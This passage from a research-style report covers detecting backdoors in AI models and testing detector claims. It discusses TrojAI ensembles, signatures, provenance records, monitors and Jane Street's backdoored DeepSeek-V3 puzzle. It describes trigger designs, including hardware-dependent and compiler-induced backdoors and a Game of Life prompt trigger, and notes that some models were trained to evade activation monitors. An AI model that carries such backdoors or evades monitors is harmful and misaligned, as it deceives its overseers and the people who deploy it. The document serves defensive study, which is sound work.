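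The first study covered nine rounds and tried two combining rules. LASSO takes a weighted sum of the scores, with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful detectors to zero. The other rule compresses all the scores into a few numbers and feeds them to a support vector machine, a standard statistical model. One of the two ensembles beat every single detector on the test set in all nine rounds, which is unsurprising because the test team had fitted them to those models. On the holdout models, an ensemble won only five rounds:

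| Round and task | LASSO ensemble | Support vector ensemble | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | **0.221** | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| 2, images | 0.716 | 0.414 | **0.383** |
| 3, images | **0.171** | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| 4, images | **0.247** | 0.259 | 0.318 |
| 5, sentiment | **0.152** | 0.179 | 0.241 |
| 6, sentiment | 0.343 | 0.337 | **0.296** |
| 7, names in text | 0.221 | **0.188** | 0.322 |
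| 8, question answering | 0.483 | 0.701 | **0.399** |
| 9, mixed language tasks | 0.487 | 0.605 | **0.391** |

Where ensembles won, they often won by a wide margin. Where they lost, they could fail badly: LASSO in the second round and the support vector ensemble in the eighth did worse than a detector that always answered 0.5. The last column picks the best detector with hindsight, which a company couldn't do. But choosing both the ensemble and the single detector by their test scores produces the same five wins and four losses. (The study's written discussion counts the sixth round as a success for the ensembles, which its own figures contradict.)

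Reese and colleagues blame overfitting, made worse by detectors that resemble one another. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds, and some pairs were almost identical. These correlations overstate the problem because two good detectors agree partly by both being right. If two detectors are each right 90% of the time on a balanced set and their errors are independent, their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.64. A company would need to know how often detectors miss the same backdoored models, which the study did not measure separately.

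The second study used random forests on the third and sixth rounds, and compared forests built from one team's detectors with forests that mixed teams. To find a small selection that would do nearly as well as the full set, the test team grouped detectors that ranked the models in a similar order, took the best from each group, and dropped any detector if shuffling its scores didn't hurt the result. In the third round they also adjusted the selection by hand to balance the teams.

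| Detectors in the forest | Round 3, holdout cross-entropy | Round 6, holdout cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| Small mixed selection | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
| Team A only | 0.295 | none eligible |
| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

Combining detectors from different teams clearly beat the best single team in both rounds, and a few varied detectors did almost as well as all of them. The smaller set was also steadier in the sixth round. When the test team repeated the exercise on 1,000 random subsets of the models, the worst cross-entropy was 0.327 for the four chosen detectors and 0.499 for all seven.

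How the scores were combined mattered too. In the sixth round, the first study's two rules also used seven detectors, but both did worse than the best single detector, while the random forest did much better than it.

Both studies tested each ensemble on models from the same round as those used to fit it. The gains therefore come from some detectors catching familiar kinds of backdoor that others miss. Neither study tested an ensemble on an unseen family of backdoors, which is the source of most misses in the opening example.

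Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence is more likely to help than combining several versions of one method. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the behavioural test still worked on the larger model, where the weight statistic had failed. Microsoft also advises against using its scanner alone. But all these methods check the same file for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues recommend adding other kinds of safeguards, such as careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring.

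### Signatures and hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. *Sentry* (2025) explains that if the publisher signs the hash, the user can check the signature and recalculate the hash from the downloaded file to see whether anyone tampered with the file on its way from the publisher.

Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature each time someone uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for a product, or trains it further. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, publishes a specification for signing models. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has used this specification on all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

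Signatures stop an attacker who swaps a file on a server or passes off an altered copy as the original, provided the company checks whose key signed it. They don't protect against a backdoor that was there before the signing. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries warn in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from March 2026, that hashes and signatures check a file only against its source and miss any change made before publication. The dishonest firm in Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example could put a valid signature on its backdoored loan classifier.

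A valid signature on the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a clean hash for the model weights doesn't show whether the document store, startup files, skills or tool descriptions the model uses have been poisoned.

The signature is often on a different file from the one that runs. Many people use a quantised model, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and usually somebody other than the developer made it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for such models, to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. None of the 198 that qualified recorded all the details needed to do this. For comparison,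 outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of the software packages in a recent version of Debian, a widely used operating system.

Better records would solve much of this. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the main files in four repositories whose publishers had disclosed their inputs. At first they could not reproduce any, but after supplying two missing details they reproduced seven of eight exactly. A match shows that whoever made the smaller file did not tamper with the weights during the conversion. But the match would be just as exact if the original weights already contained a backdoor.

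### Records of data and origin

A record of how a model was made covers some of what signatures leave out. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a structured list of a system's parts. Each model's entry should give the producer, a hash, the training methods and the lineage, including any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned. Each dataset's entry should give a hash, the sources, and the methods used to collect, clean and label the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes a similar 2026 update for general software records, which adds a hash for each component and a signature by the record's author.

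These records are most useful after researchers discover that a dataset or base model was poisoned, because a company with good records can then find every product that depends on it. A detector's operator can also use the records to look up which base model and adapter rank to use for comparison. Without this information, the weight statistics in the adapter studies were hard to interpret.

However, an accurate record can still miss the attack. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a bill of materials that correctly listed "public web text" as a source would not reveal them. A record can also be false or incomplete. The G7 elements are voluntary, and an author who has no access to the model file should enter its hash as "unknown". The working group states that the list is not sufficient by itself and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability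 scanners.

### Comparison with a reference model

When the records identify a public base model, a company can examine just the changes made by fine-tuning. Several methods do this, and Petrowitsch and colleagues put them into a common form. Each method computes a difference between the suspect model and the base model, extracts a few main directions from that difference at each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. An auditor then checks the lists for words that don't belong.

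The comparison greatly narrows the search, because fine-tuning changes much less than the original training did. A person or another system still has to recognise a suspicious word. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the backdoor's target word, so they could score each method by how high that word ranked. They describe this score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both contain it. The builders of Gaperon-8B, a research language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), planted a harmless trigger during its original training, nine tokens of Latin that make it switch from English to French. Comparing a fine-tuned copy with Gaperon-8B would miss this trigger.

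### Testing on the machine that will run the model

Detectors usually judge a model by its file and assume the file behaves the same way on every computer. This is almost true, but computers round numbers slightly differently, and an attacker can exploit the differences. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one type of graphics processor and a different label on another. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of processors, and the median altered model kept 99.8% of its original performance. The hardware acts as the trigger, so there is no suspicious patch or phrase for a detector to find.

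*Weight2Shell* (November 2026), a demonstration by the security firm CertiK, extends the idea to AI agents. Researchers typed the same greeting into a coding agent twice. The agent opened the calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA processor. The weight files on the two machines had matching hashes, so a signature check or a weight-based detector would have treated them as the same model.

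Software can create a similar gap. Companies often compile models, converting them into a form that runs faster. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports attacks in which the compiled model matched the original on nearly all ordinary inputs, so its developers would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

A company should therefore test the compiled, quantised version on the hardware that customers will use. The results will then apply to the right system, but testers still have to try an input that sets off the backdoor. Changing the model may work better against backdoors of this kind. In Möller and colleagues' experiments, a single step of fine-tuning on clean data left about 6% of the backdoors working in one type of classifier and less than 1% in the other two. Souly and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors are harder to remove this way.

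### Monitoring after deployment

A defender testing a model before deployment has to guess the trigger, but once the model is in use, the attacker has to supply it to activate the backdoor. A monitor then has a chance to catch the input or the behaviour that follows. The eight-country guidance recommends watching inputs and outputs for anomalies that could indicate a backdoor.

Some monitors look inside the model. One design, the "defection probe" from 2024, does not require knowledge of the trigger, according to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). Its builder collects the model's activations on general examples of aligned and misaligned behaviour, and subtracts one average from the other:

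v = average activation (misaligned) − average activation (aligned).

The monitor then scores each new prompt by how far the model's activations point along v. This works if the backdoor produces activations similar to those from the examples of misalignment.

The Gaperon model shows how that can fail. Researchers trained probes to recognise which language the model was processing. After the Latin trigger, the probes still classified the language as English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that would make the model answer in French was already present and affecting the output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studies the same family of models, suggests a wider problem. If a backdoor planted during the original training uses the model's normal circuits, its activations may not look unusual, so a monitor that searches for anomalies could miss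 it.

Results also vary a lot between monitors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports tests on backdoored language models in which two older activation-based detectors performed close to chance and a new method was nearly perfect. One of the backdoors responded only to users whose biography implied that they were software engineers, so the trigger had no fixed wording. These results are encouraging, but they come from the new method's developers, who also note that attackers have defeated earlier activation-based detectors by training models to evade them.

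A monitor checks every query, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day in a product that handles a million queries daily. A monitor that only records suspicious behaviour may also catch an attack too late, since an attacker may need the backdoor to work just once.

### Limits on access

In CertiK's demonstration, the coding agent had permission to run commands on the computer. Without that permission, the same model on the same Mac could have output a request to open the calculator, but the request would have failed. The eight-country guidance recommends giving AI software only the permissions its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege.

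Access limits work even if nobody knows that a backdoor exists. They do not depend on the trigger, the training method or the attack family, so there is little reason to expect them to fail on the same models as a detector. Suppose that limits prevent the harm from half of all backdoors, whether or not the detectors were trained on the attack family. Adding them to the two detectors from the start of this section would cut the share of backdoored models that go undetected and can do harm from 10.9% to about 5.5%. Adding a third detector of the same kind instead would cut it only to 10.1%.

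Limiting a model's permissions does little when the harm lies in its answers. A film-review classifier needs no extra permissions to mislabel a review, and a coding assistant can write insecure code with the permissions it needs for its normal work. In those cases, a company needs to check the output, for example by reviewing the code for security flaws.

### Reasons to keep an imperfect detector

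A detector with large blind spots can still make an attacker's job harder. The defence section of *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) arranges detectors as a ladder and examines what an attacker must give up to get past each one. Evading one check may mean accepting a weaker backdoor, more training or a trace that a different check can find. Adaptive attacks did not always succeed completely, as the tests of the randomised MNTD showed.

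Many attackers will not make the effort to evade detectors. Someone who follows a published recipe to plant a fixed trigger phrase at a high poisoning rate is making the kind of backdoor that current detectors find most easily. The eight-country guidance lists model scanners among the tools worth considering, but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

A company can also use a detector to choose which models a specialist examines first. In the hub example, the detector that catches only 44% of backdoors flags 104 models, about four of which are backdoored. A specialist who examined 104 models at random would find 0.1 backdoored models on average. Using the detector therefore lets the specialist find about 40 times as many backdoored models for the same amount of work, and the company doesn't have to trust any clean verdict to get this benefit.

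Using a detector can increase the risk if a company drops other safeguards for models that pass. With both the same detector and the access limits that stop half of all backdoors, about 28% of backdoored models could still do harm, assuming that the two fail independently. If the company lifted the limits for every model that passed, the figure would rise to 56%, compared with 50% for the limits alone.

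## How should a claim that a detector works be tested?

Before a company relies on a detector, it needs to know how the detector performs on models made by strangers, but builders usually test detectors on models they made themselves. A buyer or reviewer can partly correct for this by controlling the test, starting from the vendor's claims and repeating the test whenever the base model changes.

### Get the claim in writing

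If a vendor claims only that a detector "finds backdoors in AI models", it can explain away any miss by saying that the missed model was the wrong kind. The buyer should therefore get a precise claim before anyone runs the test. It should name the type and size of model, the attack families, the access the detector needs, the threshold, and the detection and false alarm rates to expect at that threshold. For example:

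*Given the weights of a rank-16 adapter and of its 8-billion-parameter base model, the detector flags at least 80% of adapters with a fixed trigger phrase and at most 1% of clean ones, at a threshold of 0.62.*

A claim that a detector works should state its scope, so that a tester could prove it wrong. Published claims often state part of their scope. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, present their scanner as a defence against sleeper agents, which are language models with a planted trigger, so they don't claim that it works on image classifiers.

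A claim that a detector works should name the planted behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They point out that starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, much as a trigger would, and that a model contains a nearly infinite number of such responses. A detector that flagged them all would flag every model. This argument applies best to methods that search for triggers. A detector that compares weights can detect a change without knowing the objective, but it can't tell whether the change is malicious.

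### Hold out whole families

The buyer should hold out every model from certain attack families, so that the detector's builders never train on them, because splitting one collection of models at random puts the same attacks in the training set and the test set. The buyer should also hold out some training settings and base models. Yan and colleagues saw a detection rate fall from 100% to 0% when only the training intensity changed, and a weight statistic that worked perfectly on one Qwen model failed on a larger one.

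A held-out family should differ from the training families in something the detector might depend on. The triggers in TrojAI's image models differed in many such ways. Reese and colleagues describe coloured polygons that changed the answer for every class, and others that worked only on one class, in one part of the picture, or in one colour. Another kind of trigger was a filter that tinted the whole image, such as a sepia tone. Many detectors are designed on the assumption that a trigger is a compact patch, and holding out the filters would show whether a detector depends on that assumption. Holding out blue polygons after training on red ones would reveal much less.

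A buyer can test a detector on a held-out family only if the vendor discloses which families it trained the detector on. If the vendor can retrain the detector on request, the tester can have it retrained with one family left out at a time, then test it on that family. This also shows which change caused a failure. A final batch should combine several changes, because a stranger's model is likely to differ from the training models in more than one way.

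### Why the number of families matters more than the number of models

Suppose a detector is tested on six held-out families of 100 backdoored models each and flags all 600. If the models were independent draws, the true miss rate would probably be below 0.5%. But models in one family share a type of trigger and a training recipe, so a detector often catches nearly all of them or hardly any. The test therefore provides only six observations for predicting how the detector will do on a new family.

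Let q be the share of all families on which the detector fails, where failing might mean catching fewer than 80% of the models. The chance of passing k randomly drawn families is (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

q<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>.

| Held-out families, all passed | Share of families on which the detector could still fail (95% bound) |
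|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

This is the same formula as the bound for clean models, with families in place of models. A detector that passes on all six families tested could still fail on up to 39% of families.

Adding models to each family barely helps. If the detection rate varies between families with a standard deviation σ, and the tester builds m models in each of k families, the variance of the measured average is

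σ²/k + w/(km),

where w is the average variance within a family. More models shrink only the second term. Suppose the average detection rate is 80% and σ is 30 percentage points, which makes w 0.07. Six families of ten models then give a standard error of 12.7 points. Six families of 1,000 models give 12.3 points, at a hundred times the cost, while 24 families of ten models give 6.4.

The 39% bound holds only if future attacks resemble random draws from the same pool as the six test families. They probably won't, because testers tend to choose published families, while an adaptive attacker looks for one the detector misses. The bound is therefore best read as the uncertainty that remains even under favourable conditions.

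The definition of a family also affects the result. A vendor could plant six different phrases with one training script and call them six families, which would make the table's arithmetic meaningless. The buyer should decide what counts as a family before seeing any results.

### Choose clean models that are easy to mistake

The clean models should include a matched control for each backdoored one, made from the same base model with the same data and recipe but without the poisoned examples. ToxScreen has such controls, so fine-tuning alone doesn't reveal which models are backdoored. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in a game between two teams. One team trains two similar models, one on benign data alone and the other on data that includes a hidden harmful behaviour. The two models perform almost identically on the benign data, and the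 other team must try to identify the harmful one.

Some of the matched controls should be clean models trained on data that contains the trigger, such as an odd phrase or patch, with every label correct. TrojAI did something similar in many of its backdoored image models. It put the trigger on correctly labeled pictures from classes the trigger was not supposed to affect, so that the model had to learn which classes it applied to and not just react to the patch. A detector that flags the clean controls is reacting to unusual training data rather than to a backdoor.

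Matched controls all come from the tester's own scripts, so the test also needs ordinary fine-tunes made by many people. The tester can download these but can only assume they are clean. If one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a sample of 300 would contain 0.3 backdoored models on average, too few to distort the false alarm rate much. A specialist should still examine any model the detector flags.

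The last kind of clean model has natural flaws. A tester can make some by training on data with a misleading but innocent pattern, or choose models that are unusually easy to jailbreak. The test report should give a separate false alarm rate for each kind of clean model, because a vendor could lower a combined rate by adding more models of the kinds that rarely cause false alarms. To support a false alarm rate of 1% for one kind, the tester needs about 300 models of that kind with no false alarms.

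### Fix the threshold, then report every family

If the vendor chooses the threshold after seeing the test scores, the false alarm rate means very little. Any detector, even one that outputs random numbers, will have a 0% false alarm rate on the test if the vendor sets the threshold just above the highest score given to a clean model.

The vendor should instead set the threshold on a separate group of n clean models, for example at the group's highest score. The next clean model is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n + 1, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 1/(n + 1). With 99 clean models, the expected false alarm rate is 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. This assumes that future clean models resemble the 99, and even then the actual rate could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The tester then measures the false alarm rate on new clean models without changing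 the threshold.

The main result should be the detection rate at that stated false alarm rate. AUROC is not enough, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no company would use. Suppose 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 95% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the detector catches no backdoored models, because any threshold low enough to flag one also flags that 5% of clean models.

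The report should give this detection rate for every held-out family, with the lowest beside the average. An average weights the families equally or by their numbers in the test, and neither weighting is likely to match how often attackers use each family. Chance alone can make the lowest rate look worse than the detector's true performance. If a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models in every family and the tester builds 30 models in each of six families, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 83%. A lowest rate of 10% or 20% indicates a real weakness.

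### Pay someone else to attack it

A builder who attacks their own detector will mostly try the attacks they thought of while designing it. The buyer should therefore hire an independent team to try to make new backdoored models that the detector misses. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body that tests models before critical use. Either could also test detectors.

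The result means little unless the report gives the attacking team's time and computing power, how many models it could train, and whether it could see the detector's code, its scores or only its verdicts. The report should also state how reliably each trigger had to work and how much accuracy the model could lose on ordinary inputs. The Trojan Detection Challenge required triggers to work more than 97% of the time, which excluded attackers who would accept less reliable triggers.

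The report should state the number of private tries separately. If a detector catches a share d of a team's models and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of t attempts passes is 1 − d<sup>t</sup>. For a detector that catches 95%, this is 5% after one attempt, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60, even if the team learns nothing from its failures. A real team would learn, but its attempts would also resemble one another, so the formula is only a rough guide. The report should therefore include both the share of all the team's models that the detector flagged and whether any model passed while meeting the requirements.

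The independent team should also submit clean models made with the same tools, in a proportion it keeps secret. Otherwise the vendor could learn to recognise the team's work and flag everything it sends.

### Check for shortcuts, and test again

A detector can pass all of these tests by picking up a side effect of how the testers planted their backdoors. Hughes and colleagues found several side effects in their own simple backdoors. Compared with a clean fine-tune, the backdoored models had about the same accuracy on three standard benchmarks, but their accuracy changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They were also much easier to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it was hard to recover the triggers consistently, but easy to tell that something about the models was "weird".

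A quick check is to train a simple classifier on facts that have nothing to do with triggers, such as benchmark scores, length of training and distance from the base model. If it separates backdoored from clean test models about as well as the detector does, the test results aren't evidence that the detector has found anything more. The tester can then vary the suspected shortcut, for instance by training some clean models for longer, and see whether the detector's scores for them rise.

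The tests need repeating for every new base model, and for any change to the adapter rank, the compression format or the software that runs the detector. TrojAI planned for this by requiring every official submission to be able to judge a single model and to retrain itself on a new collection of similar ones. A buyer can ask a vendor for both abilities, and for a date and version number on each test report. A rerun can be smaller than the original test, but it should include a few backdoored models from each family and new clean models, since the old threshold may no longer fit.

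### TrojAI's sealed tests

Secrecy is the hardest part of the protocol to arrange, because a vendor must not see the test models and may not want to hand over its code. TrojAI solved this with what Reese and colleagues call sequestered evaluation. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any suitable machine, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the detector on models the team had never seen and posted the scores on a public web page.

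Reese and colleagues explain that if the programme had sent the test models to the teams, researchers could have inspected the models by hand or adjusted their methods for each one, and the results would have measured the researchers' skill as well as the software's performance. In sealed testing, the detector has to work without its authors' help. This takes extra effort because research code is often written to run with its author present, so NIST supplied a template and a small server where teams could check that their container ran.

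NIST ran outside teams' code on government computers. Each container ran in its own virtual machine with no network access, so it could not send out the test models or interfere with another team's run. Every team had to name a contact at its institution. After each run, NIST returned the detector's log files to the team. A container could in principle write details of the hidden models into its log, so a buyer who copies this design should return only the scores.

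Repeated testing also leaks information, because a team that submits many versions will tend to keep the luckiest. The August 2020 test set had 144 models, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80. If a team submitted 20 versions of that quality with independent errors, the best would score about 0.87. The holdout set is meant to catch this. Test and holdout scores matched closely in one image round, which suggests that a submission limit and a second hidden set can work.

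The sizes of the three sets changed over the programme:

| Round | Training models released | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | none |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
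| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

The number of training models declined unevenly, and one cybersecurity round in March 2024 still provided 384 models. Smaller training sets are more realistic, but they make failures harder to interpret, since a poor score may reflect a weak method or too few examples. The last three rounds in the table had no holdout set, so they lacked the check for lucky submissions.

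TrojAI drew its test and holdout sets from the same process as its training set. Keeping those sets sealed protected against cheating and overfitting, but it did not test detectors on backdoor families absent from training. A buyer needs a test that uses both sealed data and backdoor families held out of training.

### Jane Street's three models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that works as a blind test. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model with 671 billion parameters, about 75 times as many as the largest model in TrojAI. Entrants had to find each model's trigger, which the firm described in its announcement as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior" (quoted in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*).

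zxsimon, an entrant, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on training. Entrants received the full weights, an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activations, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the results Jane Street published after the contest. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The model responded by working out the next position.

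Entrants could easily tell that the models had changed. Subtracting the public DeepSeek-V3 weights showed that the differences were all in three parts of the attention mechanism. One entrant, who had given up on analysing the activations, compared weights on the last day and noticed that several early layers responded to tokens containing "O" and ".O". The entrant then got the idea of the Game of Life from Google's Gemini model. The behaviour disappeared when the entrant typed "Solve this:" before the grid, so ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find it.

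Several entrants found striking behaviour that was not the backdoor. In one coding task, tushard noticed that the first model stored passwords insecurely when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." but not when the year was 2026. The insecure code also appeared after "Hello.", and the year was not the planted trigger. A promising lead on the second model failed when tushard tried the same prompt on the first and got the same kind of response. Jane Street's list of false leads included jailbreak-like answers and unprompted German text.

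zxsimon used stricter controls. The team guessed a planted output for each large model and used an automated search to find inputs that produced it. The search failed when the team swapped the outputs between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. These are good controls, yet the team's answer for the first model, an endlessly repeated "ODE", does not match the Game of Life trigger. zxsimon had expressed doubt about that answer. A control can show that a behaviour is specific to one model without showing that someone planted it.

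zxsimon also tried a probe meant to recognise deceptive behaviour from a model's activations, and found that harmless strings of unusual text scored about as high as real triggers. Without the harmless strings, the probe might have looked like a success.

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, another entrant, Kruger (2026), reported solving all three large models, which conflicts with the outcome Jane Street announced. A tester who writes down the answers in advance can settle such disputes, provided the answers are right. The warm-up trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often activated the backdoor too. Testers should measure what their own backdoors respond to before they write down the answers, or they may mark a correct solution as wrong.

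The puzzle tested whether entrants could find triggers, which is harder than detecting that a backdoor exists. All three large models had backdoors and the entrants knew it, so the results give no false alarm rate. The sources also do not give the number of entrants. The puzzle is good evidence that skilled people with full access to the weights can fail to find a trigger in a very large model, but it doesn't show how often an automatic detector would have flagged such a model. Adding a few clean fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3 and asking entrants to pick out the backdoored models would have tested detection too.

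### When the full test costs too much

This test may be too expensive for large models, but it is much more affordable for small adapters. It requires training 440 models: six held-out families of 30 models, a matched control for each of those 180 models, 60 flawed clean models and 20 models from an independent team. Jane Street apparently used nearly 7,000 GPU-hours per large model, and at that rate the test would take almost three million GPU-hours. Small adapters might take an hour each, or 440 GPU-hours in total.

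A tester with a smaller budget should use more families and fewer models from each. Ten families of five, for example, require only 50 backdoored models. The tester can count a family as passed if the detector flags at least three of its five models. A detector that catches 95% of a family's models will almost always pass that family, and one that catches 10% will pass less than 1% of the time. The test is unreliable for detection rates in between, but it will usually reveal the large drops in detection that matter most. Passing all ten families gives a bound of 26% instead of 39%.

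The tester can also get clean models easily by downloading 100 ordinary fine-tunes, which take only storage and time to scan. If the detector flags none, its false alarm rate on such models is probably below 3%. Ten matched controls would show whether it is reacting to the tester's own recipe. An independent researcher with a week and 20 models can stand in for a full attack team, if the report states these limits. Public collections such as those from TrojAI and ToxScreen are already built, but a vendor may have trained on them, so a good score there is useful mainly for deciding which detectors to test properly.

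Blind tests can also be small. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a company's announcement from July 2026, describes seven small models: one that demonstrates the mechanism, five decoys and one with a secret trigger. Before the launch, the company made a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so anyone can later check that it did not change the answer. The company reports that every published scanner it could run on its language models missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious. This is weak evidence about the scanners, because the company chose the backdoor and has an interest in the result, but a buyer could copy the design. A detector that guesses would rank the backdoored model first among the six models other than the demonstration one time in six, and would do so in two separate sets only one time in 36.

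Several buyers could also jointly pay one organization to build a sealed collection. The organization would need to replace part of it regularly, because vendors learn something about the collection from each score.

If even the reduced test is too expensive for models of a certain size, the vendor can limit the claim to the sizes it tested. A detector tested only on 8-billion-parameter models can still be useful for those, as long as nobody relies on it for a 671-billion-parameter model.

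### One detector, two test reports

A hypothetical detector reads the weights of language-model adapters. Its vendor trained it on adapters for base model A and tested it on 400 more made with the same script. A buyer then tested it with the full protocol, using a threshold the vendor had already set on 200 other clean adapters. All figures are illustrative.

| | As advertised | After the protocol |
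|---|---|---|
| Claim | Detects backdoored language models | Detects fixed-phrase backdoors in rank-16 adapters for base model A |
| Threshold | Chosen on the test models | Fixed in advance |
| Detection: fixed phrases, usual training | 98% (196 of 200) | 97% (29 of 30) |
| Detection: fixed phrases, fewer poisoned examples | not tested | 80% (24 of 30) |
| Detection: fixed phrases, heavier training | not tested | 53% (16 of 30) |
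| Detection: insecure code | not tested | 70% (21 of 30) |
| Detection: writing-style triggers | not tested | 30% (9 of 30) |
| Detection: topic triggers | not tested | 10% (3 of 30) |
| Average detection rate | 98% | 57% |
| Lowest detection rate | not reported | 10% |
| False alarms: clean adapters from the tester's script | 1% (2 of 200) | 1% (2 of 180) |
| False alarms: ordinary fine-tunes | not tested | 4% (12 of 300) |
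| False alarms: flawed clean models | not tested | 18% (11 of 60) |
| Detection: independent team's backdoors | not tested | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Base model B, same threshold, fixed phrases | not tested | 40% detected (12 of 30), 11% false alarms (11 of 100) |

The advertised figures were accurate, and the buyer reproduced them in a test on the same kind of backdoor. Given those figures, a clean verdict cuts the odds of a backdoor about fiftyfold. A company that believed this might install any adapter that passed, reject any that was flagged, and relax its other safeguards.

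The second report supports much less. If the six families were equally common, a clean verdict would cut the odds of a backdoor by just over half. It would cut the odds of a backdoor with a topic trigger by only about 6%, so the company has no reason to lift its limits on what an approved model may do. Automatic rejection also looks like a poor choice, because it would throw out 4% of honest fine-tunes. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about 1.4% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

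The company can still use the detector to decide which of the adapters for base model A a specialist should examine first, since the flagged ones would contain about 14 times as many backdoors as a random sample of the same size. For base model B, it should wait until the vendor has set a new threshold and repeated the test.
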